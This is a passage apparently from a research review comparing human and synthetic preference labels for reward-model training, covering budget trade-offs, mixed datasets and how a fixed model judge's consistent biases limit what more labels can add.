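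Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, adding more made little difference or did harm. Human data on helpfulness became competitive only at $13,000, or 10,000 comparisons, where it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, human data never caught up with synthetic data. Small human datasets could also make a model worse. One model's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human comparisons and took about 6,000 to recover.

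This result doesn't show that a model's judgement is better than a person's, because some of the difference may come from who wrote the responses rather than who judged them. The human datasets contained responses from other sources, and each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses in its dataset. The final win rates also came from a language model's judgements. That model agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other, but this was measured on only 50 comparisons per task.

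Combining human and synthetic data did not help. One model won 52–56% of the time on summaries when 95–99% of a $13,000 budget was spent on human comparisons, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues combined the data without choosing which pairs people should judge. Xu and colleagues made better use of expensive human labels by sending people the pairs that the model had probably got wrong.

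Other studies try to calculate the best division of labelling work. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), people label a limited number of selected comparisons and a model predicts the rest. The paper also describes a 2025 method by Miranda and colleagues, which predicts how well a reward model would perform with different mixtures of human and model labels and picks the mixture with the best predicted performance. Miranda and colleagues tested this on reward models and best-of-n sampling, but not on policy training. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides a budget between correct answers and human judgements of a model's answers. It proves that its estimator is optimal as the amount of data grows, but the proof does not cover policy training.

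### What a fixed judge can add

A judge's labels can reflect only what the judge has already learned, however many responses it labels. A general language model used as the judge may have learned things that are missing from the developer's own labels, because it was trained on a great deal of other text and feedback. Its labels can pass this new information to the reward model, but only a limited amount as long as the judge stays the same.

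Suppose the judge consistently overrates some quality, such as length, by 0.2 points. The random error from n labels on close pairs is about 2/√n, so 100 labels leave an error of 0.2 and 10,000 leave 0.02. With enough labels from the judge, the random error almost disappears but the 0.2 bias remains. If people have no such bias, 100 human labels at $1.30 each ($130 in total) would measure that quality about as accurately as an unlimited number from the judge.

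This may be why Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic data stopped helping so early, since one model wrote all the responses and another labelled them. They had the labelling model vote 32 times on each pair, and 92% of its votes on helpfulness agreed with the majority. Repeated voting removes random variation but can't correct a mistake the labelling model makes every time.

A model judge can use new information if people keep supplying it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives its model judges the guidelines written for human labellers, along with up to eight examples from a trusted set of labelled pairs. A developer could add human comparisons of the current policy's responses to such a set in every round. The judge would then use each new human label to assess many similar pairs, and people could spend their time on the kinds of response the judge has not yet learned to assess.
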